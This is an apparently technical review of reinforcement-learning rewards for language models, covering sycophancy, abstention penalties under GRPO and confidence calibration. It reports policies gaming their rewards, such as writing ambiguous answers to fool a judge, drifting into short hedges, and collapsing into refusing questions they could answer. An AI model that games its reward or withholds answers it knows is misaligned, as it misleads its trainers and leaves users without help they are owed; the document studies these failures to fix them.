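In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) try to directly reward models for distinguishing pressure from evidence. They define *pressure* as a social cue that pushes towards an answer without supporting it, such as a claim to expertise ("As a doctor, you should agree with me") or a repeated "Are you sure?". *Evidence* is information that bears on the question, such as a user's explanation of how a drug is absorbed.

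They define two properties. Take a question $Q$, a passage $C$ that supports one answer, an opposing passage $C'$, and a pressuring message $P$. A policy $\pi$ has *pressure independence* if the message makes no difference:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid C, Q).$$

It has *evidence responsiveness* if swapping the passage does make a difference:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q).$$

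A policy needs both, since one that ignored everything in the prompt except the question would pass the first test perfectly.

The training data consists of 800 contrastive groups, 200 each from mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion. Each group has one question, two opposing passages and three strengths of pressure, and the user always pushes the same opinion $o$. The passage therefore supports the user in half of the pressured prompts and contradicts them in the other half. The model also answers once per passage without pressure, and the reward compares the pressured answer $y$ with this baseline answer $b$. The comparison uses a small language-inference model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

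The reward has five terms, and each of them blocks a cheap way of scoring well on the others.

| Term | Formula | Degenerate answer it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance, $R_p$ | $1 - \text{contradicts}(b, y)$ | Changing position because the user insisted |
| Context fidelity, $R_c$ | $\text{entails}(b, y)$ | Giving the same answer whatever the passage says |
| Position consistency, $R_{pos}$ | $\text{entails}(b, y) - \text{contradicts}(b, y)$, only when the passage opposes the user | Saying something neutral that takes no side |
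| Generic agreement, $R_g$ (subtracted) | $\text{hedges}(y) + \text{entails}(o, y)$ | Hedging and sounding agreeable without committing |
| Factual correctness, $R_q$ | $\text{entails}(b, y)$, only for mathematics and physics | Drifting from the right answer where there is one |

For mathematics and physics, the total is

$$R = w_q R_q + w_c R_c + w_p R_p + w_{pos} R_{pos} - w_g R_g.$$

For the other two subjects $R_q$ drops out and its weight goes to $R_p$.

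A hypothetical example shows why one term isn't enough. Suppose the passage contradicts the user, and the policy replies that there are many views on the matter. The inference model might give this reply a 5 per cent chance of entailment and a 5 per cent chance of contradiction. For a clear answer that follows the passage, it might give 90 per cent and 2 per cent. The pressure resistance scores would be nearly the same, at 0.95 for the vague reply and 0.98 for the clear one, while the position consistency scores would be 0 and 0.88.

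Even with all this, the policy drifted into short hedges early in training when there was no minimum length, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. When the answers in a group are nearly the same, GRPO has almost nothing to learn from, so the policy tends to keep giving short hedges. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by first training the model to imitate the answers it gave without pressure, and by using a fairly strong KL penalty. The finished models wrote answers of about 270 to 285 tokens.

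The most useful results come from SycophancyEval, a public test by Sharma and colleagues, because its prompts look different from the training data. When the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, but it remained common. Llama-3.1's rate, for example, fell from 71.5 to 55 per cent. The rate of caving to "Are you sure?" was already low and fell by up to 4 points. On another benchmark, the models validated users' feelings less readily but were no better at challenging a misleading framing or a dubious moral claim.

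Mohsin and colleagues also removed the reward terms one at a time, and each removal mostly worsened the measure that resembled the missing term. Without the generic agreement penalty, for instance, their score for empty agreement rose from 0 to 0.29. Because the measures use the same kind of inference model as the reward, this shows that each term changes what it was designed to change, but not that this was the right thing to change. The measures also need caution because, after the imitation stage, they report a value of −0.775 for a quantity defined as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative.

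Two of the terms are weaker than their names suggest. $R_q$ has the same formula as $R_c$, so adding it only gives that formula more weight on factual questions. It doesn't check the answer against an independent source of truth, and if the pressure-free answer is wrong, the reward favours repeating the error. $R_g$ penalises the policy for endorsing the user's opinion even when the passage supports that opinion. On those prompts it conflicts with $R_p$ and $R_c$, which have to outweigh it. They seem to have done so here, since Llama-3.1 kept its position slightly more often after training whether or not the passage supported the user. A heavier weight on $R_g$ could have taught it to disagree with users even when the evidence supported them.

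### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward derived from the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. The reward requires no correct answers, and it doesn't require the passages and baselines that Mohsin and colleagues' method does.

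Here the respondents are the 64 answers that GRPO samples for one prompt. The prompt contains a true/false question and the user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and a percentage, its prediction of how many will say "true". Let $\bar{x}$ be the share of the group that gives a particular answer, and $\bar{y}$ the geometric mean of the group's predictions for that answer. The *information score* of a response that gives that answer is

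$$I = \log\frac{\bar{x}}{\bar{y}}.$$

The *prediction score* rewards response $i$ for an accurate guess $y_i$ about the group:

$$P_i = \bar{x}\,\big(\log y_i - \log \bar{x}\big) + (1-\bar{x})\,\big(\log(1-y_i) - \log(1-\bar{x})\big).$$

It is zero for a perfect guess and negative otherwise. The reward is the sum of the two.

Suppose five responses in a group of eight give the true answer, three repeat the user's false belief, and all eight predict an even split. The true answer's share is 0.625 and its predicted share is 0.5, so its information score is $\log 1.25 = +0.22$. The false answer scores $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. All eight responses lose 0.03 for their imperfect predictions. The totals are +0.19 and −0.32, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.77 and −1.29.

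The predictions can make the method favour a minority answer. Suppose five of the eight responses repeat the user's false belief, and all eight had predicted that 80 per cent would. The false answer is then less common than expected and gets −0.33 in total, while the true answer, with only three votes, gets +0.55. The method is supposed to counter sycophancy in this way because the user's opinion is in the prompt for every response. Each prediction can therefore allow for some responses echoing that opinion, so an echo shouldn't be surprisingly common.

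The protection depends on good predictions. If the same eight responses had predicted an even split, the five echoes would have received the +0.19. For this reason, Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the predictions improved, and it did in four of their five runs with these scores. They prove that in a large group a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, but the proof assumes that the responses behave like rational survey respondents with private beliefs, and it doesn't establish that GRPO will therefore make the model honest.

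In their main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3, it largely did. The share of answers that flipped when the user's opinion was added fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent, while accuracy without it slipped by two points. Retraining with different rewards gave these changes, in percentage points:

| Training | Flips | Accuracy under pressure |
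|---|---|---|
| Both scores | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| GRPO on correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Imitating correct answers, with and without user opinions | −23 | +22 |

The information score failed by itself because it gave the policy no incentive to make honest predictions, and the policy collapsed into giving one answer to everything. The prediction score by itself reduced flips, which the theory can't explain because that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. This makes it doubtful that the full reward works for the reason its designers give.

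There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The test set had only 100 questions, so each point in the table is roughly one question, and each reward got a single training run. On three of four other small models, flips on the true/false questions barely changed. The run in the last row of the table also used about one-eightieth of the computing power. The Bayesian Truth Serum is attractive only when there are no correct answers to train on.

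The method's most fundamental limit is that it elicits the model's beliefs, which may be false. A model that believes Upper Volta changed its name in 1983 would learn to defend that date against a user who gives the correct one. Mytsyk and colleagues also show that a group in which every response states the opposite of its belief would receive as much reward as an honest group. They argue that training won't reach that state because it starts close to honesty, and groups that mix honest and inverted responses receive less reward.

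### When less flattery means less listening

Models that resist users' mistakes often resist good information as well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked four recent models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's first answer. Half of the claims were right. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 per cent of the time, so Opus looks far better on this measure. When the claim came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet.

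They then tried system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in two small open models, adjustments to internal activations. These lowered the adoption of users' claims, but the adoption of reliable sources' claims fell too (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90). In the open models, they also searched separately for the 1,000 weights most responsible for sycophancy and the 1,000 most responsible for updating on reliable sources, and about a third were on both lists. None of these interventions was a reward, but a reward that discourages agreement acts on the same networks and could easily have the same side effect.

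Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users can also reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The fine-tuned models accepted only 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards useful steps of reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 per cent.

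Letting a model think may loosen the link. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "Are you sure?" and counted both the right answers they abandoned and the wrong answers they repaired. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $q$ the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,q,$$

so the challenge helps whenever $a$ is below $c/(c+q)$. With room for only 96 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model repaired 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones, and accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens it repaired 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

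Lee also altered the model's activations to stop it caving when it had to answer without reasoning. Caving fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but repairs fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so accuracy didn't improve. Someone who measured only caving would have concluded that the change had worked completely. The flip rate that Mytsyk and colleagues use has a similar problem, because it counts every changed answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right.

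### Pairing wrong users with right ones

The standard safeguard is to train on pairs of prompts that ask the same question, with the user suggesting a wrong answer in one and the right answer in the other. The reward favours correcting the user in the first and agreeing in the second. On questions with two options, a policy that always agrees or always contradicts the user answers only half the prompts correctly. To do better, a policy has to use more than the user's suggestion.

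Training a model only to resist users, or only to agree with them, teaches it to do so whether or not they are right. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong arguments lost the ability to accept right ones, and that models trained only to accept got worse at resisting. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that saw only users with correct answers to arithmetic problems and learned to confirm wrong answers too. The paper's test covers three cases: the user gives no answer, a right one or a wrong one. These cases are also a sensible minimum for training data. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used a similar mix of plain questions and examples of resisting a wrong user and giving way to a right one.

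The pairs should balance users who are right with users who are wrong. If 80 per cent of the users in the data are wrong, a policy that always contradicts the user gets 80 per cent of two-option questions right, and training will reinforce that behaviour. The wording also has to match. If the users who are right sound confident and the ones who are wrong add "but I'm not sure", the policy can learn to follow confidence. With GRPO, if all the sampled answers to the correct user's prompt agree with that user, they may all get the same score, and that half of the pair then provides no training signal. Developers should therefore include questions that the policy sometimes gets wrong even when the prompt contains the right answer.

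Pairs built this way still reward the outcome, not the reasoning. When a user guesses correctly but offers no support, the model has little reason to change its answer, yet it is rewarded for giving in. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether an update was justified should depend on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turned out to be true. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as support. Mohsin and colleagues treat a claim to be a doctor as pure pressure, but a real doctor's opinion on a medical question is some evidence, and a policy that gives it no weight discards information.

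A fuller design would independently vary whether the user is right and whether they give a reason the model can check. The reward should clearly favour accepting a right answer backed by a good reason and holding firm against a wrong answer given with no reason. When the user asserts the right answer without a reason, rewarding the model for saying how sure it is may do more good than rewarding it for either agreeing or refusing to agree.

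## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Removing a preference for agreement doesn't settle what the policy should do when it doesn't know the answer, so the reward must also assign a score to "I don't know". The simplest case is a question with a known answer, where a program or a grader can sort every response into right, wrong or abstained.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

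Training on checkable questions commonly gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns none, so the policy scores better on average by guessing, however small the chance. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, attribute this argument to Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which blames both training and benchmarks for hallucination because both grade this way. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors, giving abstentions partial or zero credit, and stating the scoring rule.

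Under GRPO, a reward that scores abstentions the same as errors can make abstention less likely but never more likely. If a group of sampled answers contains a right answer, the abstentions in it score below the group's average and become less likely. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, all the scores are equal and nothing changes.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models with this reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Both models soon stopped abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B had rarely abstained before training, and its right answers rose from 39 to 56 per cent while its wrong answers fell from 55 to 44 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on a third of the questions before training. Its right answers rose from 23 to 37 per cent, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5 to 63 per cent.

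### Setting the price of a wrong answer

Now take $L$ points off for a wrong answer and keep abstention at zero. If $q$ is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L,$$

which beats abstaining exactly when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input. With a penalty of 1, a policy should answer when its confidence is above 50 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90 per cent. With $L = 4.5$ the threshold is about 82 per cent, so a policy with a 70 per cent chance of being right should abstain, because answering would earn $0.7 - 4.5 \times 0.3 = -0.65$ on average.

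In the Burkina Faso example, the policy is right 60 per cent of the time, so the break-even penalty is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The policy should say 1984 if the penalty is lower than that and decline, as D does, if it is higher. The developer sets the penalty to reflect how much harm a wrong year would do.

Rewarding or penalising abstention also moves the threshold. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, the threshold becomes $(L+a)/(1+L)$. A wrong-answer penalty of 1 with an abstention reward of 0.5 therefore gives the same threshold, 75 per cent, as a wrong-answer penalty of 3 with no abstention reward.

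All this describes what a rational test-taker would do if it knew $q$. Training doesn't calculate $q$, and it can produce quite different behavior.

### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the simplest version of the rule: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-valued reward that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. If a group consists of two responses, one an abstention and the other an error, the two-valued reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the error −1, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1.

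The four Burkina Faso answers now score +1, −1, +1 and 0. Their advantages are +0.90 for A and C, −1.51 for B and −0.30 for D. The abstention still loses ground, but only a fifth as much as the confident falsehood. It loses ground because two of the three attempts were right. With this reward, an abstention's advantage is positive exactly when the group holds more wrong answers than right ones, which is the 50 per cent threshold again, estimated from a handful of samples. (Wei's team describe any group with a right answer in it as one that discourages abstention. With one right answer and two wrong ones, though, the formula still favours it.)

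The main experiment used CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, each with up to 50 retrieved web pages. The prompt allowed the answer "I don't know", and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers against a reference.

| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
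| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points, which is worthwhile for almost any use. Accuracy fell further elsewhere. Over four benchmarks it averaged 44.4 per cent with the three-valued reward and 52.2 per cent with the two-valued one, and on MuSiQue, where questions take several steps, it was 15.0 per cent against 26.1. The policy mostly abstained on questions where abstaining made sense. On CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

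Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that zero is best. A reward of −0.5 produced 57.7 per cent right answers and 26.9 per cent wrong, while +0.5 produced 50.5 per cent right and 15.8 per cent wrong. But they compared the settings by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1. If avoiding one wrong answer is worth losing more than about 1.7 right ones, +0.5 did better than zero.

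When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model during training, the policy abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got none right. Strict matching probably caused this, because reference answers cover only some of the valid ways to phrase an answer, as Gao and colleagues note. If a checker recognises half of the right answers, a policy that is always right appears to be right half the time. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, that policy scores no better on average than one that always abstains, and any less reliable policy does best by never answering.

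Policies can also exploit language-model judges. When Gao and colleagues had one judge classify responses as right, wrong or uncertain, the policy learned to write ambiguous answers, which the judge could classify as right if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. "It may have been 1984, though I'm not certain" would then earn +1 or 0 but never −1, so the policy would no longer be penalized for errors. They fixed this by identifying refusals through set phrases and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

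### Collapse into refusing everything

The same three-valued reward did much worse on NaturalQuestions. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 54 per cent of questions after training and got 35 per cent right, fewer than before. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83 per cent, and its right answers fell from 23 to 12 per cent. In a run with a batch size of 64, the policy quickly began abstaining on every question and stopped learning.

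Gao's team blame groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. An abstention always scores higher than an error in such a group, and GRPO makes its advantage large by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One abstention among seven errors gets an advantage of +2.65. Some of these groups come from questions that the policy can sometimes answer. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right, all eight fail 43 per cent of the time. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the reward no longer moves the policy back towards answering. The team call this the "abstention trap".

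That explains why abstention rises on questions the policy gets wrong. Why should it also rise on questions the policy gets right? Che and colleagues answer this with a simplified model in which the policy passes each question through a gate. It answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $m = (1+L)q - L$ for what answering earns on average. The total push that training gives to $v$ is then

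$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big),$$

where $v_0$ is the starting model's value and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Collapse then goes as follows.

1. Answering everything loses points. Say the policy gets 80 per cent of the questions right a quarter of the time, and the other 20 per cent right 95 per cent of the time. With $L = 4.5$, answering earns −3.13 on the hard questions and +0.73 on the easy ones, or −2.36 overall.
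2. The questions share a gate, so the pressure to stop answering hard questions also makes the policy less likely to answer easy ones.
3. As the policy answers less, $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time and 0.001 at 0.1 per cent. This factor multiplies the whole bracket, so the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull fade together.
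4. Meanwhile the training curve looks healthy. If the policy answers both kinds of question equally often, the mean reward rises from −2.36 at full coverage to −0.24 at 10 per cent and −0.02 at 1 per cent. (*Coverage* is the share of questions that the policy answers.) A policy that answered only the easy questions would earn about +0.15.

The KL penalty in the third step is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model, but it is too small to deter the policy from refusing every question. If the starting model answers 88 per cent of questions and refuses the rest, a policy that refuses all of them has a divergence of $\log(1/0.12)$, or 2.1, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 subtracts only 0.02 points for that. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy, would make the penalty for total refusal infinite, but RLHF doesn't normally do this.

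Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture much like the one in the first step, and restricted the first position of each response to either answering or refusing. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, because it still got 94 to 97 per cent right when they forced it to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median on the easy ones stayed at 1.000.

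A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, though few developers would wait that long. The experiments used one family of models and a mixture built to cause the problem, and they didn't test refusals written in free text. They show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

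### How GRPO can erase the chosen penalty

Those runs did not use GRPO's normalisation, which causes a separate problem. Suppose the policy rarely answers, so that a group of $G$ responses contains one answer with reward $r$ and $G-1$ abstentions with reward zero. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}.$$

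The size of $r$ cancels, leaving only its sign. In a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9. The average advantage of answering is therefore proportional to $2q - 1$, which changes sign at $q = 1/2$. At a 70 per cent chance of being right, the rule with $L = 4.5$ gives an expected score of −0.65, but the average advantage is $0.7 \times 2.65 - 0.3 \times 2.65 = +1.06$, so training encourages an answer that the rule was designed to deter.

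When the policy answers often, the push has the right sign again. On questions between the two thresholds, where the policy has a 50 to 82 per cent chance of being right, training therefore lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is low. Che and colleagues show that a policy with a separate gate for each question settles at an answer rate of the order of one in $G$, so the group size $G$ determines how often it answers.

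Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, restores the chosen penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose scores are all equal and samples new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse either, because the expected push from the reward is the same for each sampled response.

### Predicting and spotting a collapse

The proof of collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a gate whose input has a limited range, and abstention must be an action the policy chooses during training. Removing any one of these conditions prevents collapse in the class of models Che and colleagues analyse.

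A developer can check the first condition before training by comparing the starting model's accuracy with the threshold. The condition is fairly common. Only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that uses the +1, 0, −1 rule, launched in 2025.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that happens to test this check. They kept the penalty at 1 and varied the abstention reward on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B 67.5 per cent.

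| Abstention reward | Threshold for answering | Granite abstained | Qwen3 abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7 to 78 per cent when the threshold rose from 37.5 to 50 per cent, and its accuracy lies between those two thresholds. Qwen3's accuracy is above every threshold in the table, and it never collapsed into abstention. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by about ten points, but Granite's jump is too large to be noise.

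The same comparison largely explains why the same reward looked good on CRAG and bad on NaturalQuestions. Training used rewards of +1, 0 and −1 in every row below.

| Model and questions | Right answers per wrong answer, before | Right, before → after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 2.4 | 65% → 56% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with retrieval | 1.3 | 49% → 50% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with retrieval | 1.1 | 49% → 57% | 24% |
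| Granite-3.3-2B, medical | 0.9 | 45% → 15% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without retrieval | 0.9 | 40% → 39% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 0.7 | 39% → 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without retrieval | 0.6 | 31% → 25% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 0.5 | 23% → 12% | 83% |

A policy ought to abstain more on harder questions, so the last column isn't a bad sign by itself. The loss of right answers is more worrying. All five models that started with more wrong answers than right ones lost some right answers, but the losses ranged from about one point to thirty, so starting that way makes a collapse possible but not certain. Che and colleagues explain the success on CRAG similarly. Retrieval or careful selection of questions plausibly kept accuracy high enough that answering every question didn't lose points. With a penalty of 1, there is also nothing for GRPO's normalisation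 to remove.

Mean reward is misleading here, so developers should log coverage next to it. Coverage ought to fall on hard questions, so the overall figure isn't enough. A better measure is how often the policy still answers a few hundred held-out questions that the starting model reliably gets right. Occasionally forcing the policy to answer them shows whether it has forgotten the answers or is just declining to give them. It also helps to track the share of groups that contain only abstentions, because the policy learns nothing from their rewards. At an answer rate of 0.1 per cent, 99 per cent of groups of eight contain only abstentions.

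### Remedies

*KARL*'s remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the group. An abstention scores −1, the same as an error, if any response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. The first stage of training uses this reward on half the questions and a right-or-wrong reward on the other half, which keeps many of the groups that cause the trap from affecting training. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward on all questions.

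With the new method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7 per cent of NaturalQuestions correctly and 16.7 per cent incorrectly, compared with 34.9 and 11.5 per cent under the plain three-valued reward. This is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one. For Qwen2.5-7B the break-even ratio was 0.75, so the new method scored worse under the plain reward. This is hard to see from the reliability score that Gao and colleagues report, partly because that score is zero both for a policy that refuses every question and for one that gets every question wrong.

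The staging seems to have helped more than the adaptive reward. When Llama was trained with only the adaptive reward from the start, it got 36 per cent right and abstained on 50 per cent, close to its result with the plain reward. The adaptive reward also does fairly little to discourage guessing. If the other seven responses in a group all attempt an answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 20 per cent, ignoring normalisation.

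*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for abstention smoothly. If $\hat q$ is the share of right answers among a group's attempts, an abstention receives a credit of $1 - 2\hat q$, which is +1 when every attempt failed and −1 when every attempt succeeded. Adding this credit directly to the reward would change the mean and spread used to normalise every response in the group. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12 under the plain reward, but only 1.54 if each abstention is credited with 0.67, so the policy learns less from a rare success on a hard question. *TIAR* therefore adds the credit to the abstentions' advantages after normalisation, which leaves the other advantages unchanged.

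The evidence for the method is weak. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain when they should, it beat the plain reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, in a single training run. If each reward were equally likely to win on each set, the method would do at least that well about a third of the time. The method may also make a collapse more likely, since it adds one point to every abstention's advantage in a group of errors and abstentions, and Gao and colleagues attribute the trap to such groups.

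Some policies never abstain, so training has no abstentions to reward. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on hard mathematics questions before reinforcement learning and never did afterwards, when it got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong. In another run, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that model abstained on 39 per cent of questions and got 35 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. They present this as halving the untrained model's errors, but compared with the run without fine-tuning, right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by 8.

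A more careful warm-up, which used "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong, did even worse on mathematics, with 21 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong. Jha's team suspect that this warm-up taught the model to abstain too much for reinforcement learning to undo.

Che and colleagues would remove abstention from training. The policy would answer every question and report its confidence, and the user would see the answer only if that confidence met a threshold applied at deployment. A developer could then require more certainty for medical questions than for trivia without retraining the policy.

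## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Che and colleagues' proposal works only if the policy's stated confidence reflects how likely its answer is to be right. To get a stated confidence, the prompt simply tells the policy to write an answer and then, in a marked field, the probability that the answer is right. But if the reward depends only on the answer, the policy gets the same reward whatever probability it states, so the probability needs a separate score.

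### Why squared error favours honesty

Let $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and $p$ the true chance of being right. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty that depends on $q$ and $c$. It is *proper* if stating $q = p$ gives the lowest average penalty whatever $p$ is, and *strictly proper* if every other value of $q$ gives a higher one.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared error $(q-c)^2$. Its average is

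$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The plain distance $|q-c|$ is not, because its average is $p + q(1-2p)$, which falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. Under that penalty, a policy with a 60 per cent chance of being right does best by claiming 100 per cent.

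The chance $p$ reflects the policy's uncertainty, not randomness in the facts. Even though the answer "1984" is correct, a stated confidence of 60 per cent is accurate if the policy's most probable answer is right six times in ten on questions where it is similarly uncertain.

### Correctness minus squared error

The Brier score makes a bad reward by itself because the policy chooses both the answer and the stated confidence. It can easily get the lowest possible penalty, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a model they had already trained to be accurate. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

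Their own reward adds a point for being right:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, so honest reporting ($q = p$) earns $p^2$. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

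| True chance of being right | States 0% | States 30% | States 80% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.39 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0 | **0.09** | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0% | **0** | −0.09 | −0.64 | −1.00 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration with *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is zero.

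| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
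| Mathematics: correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Calibration had almost no downside on familiar questions. On unfamiliar tasks, the error fell by roughly half, but the remaining gap of 21 to 25 points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach requires training and running two models.

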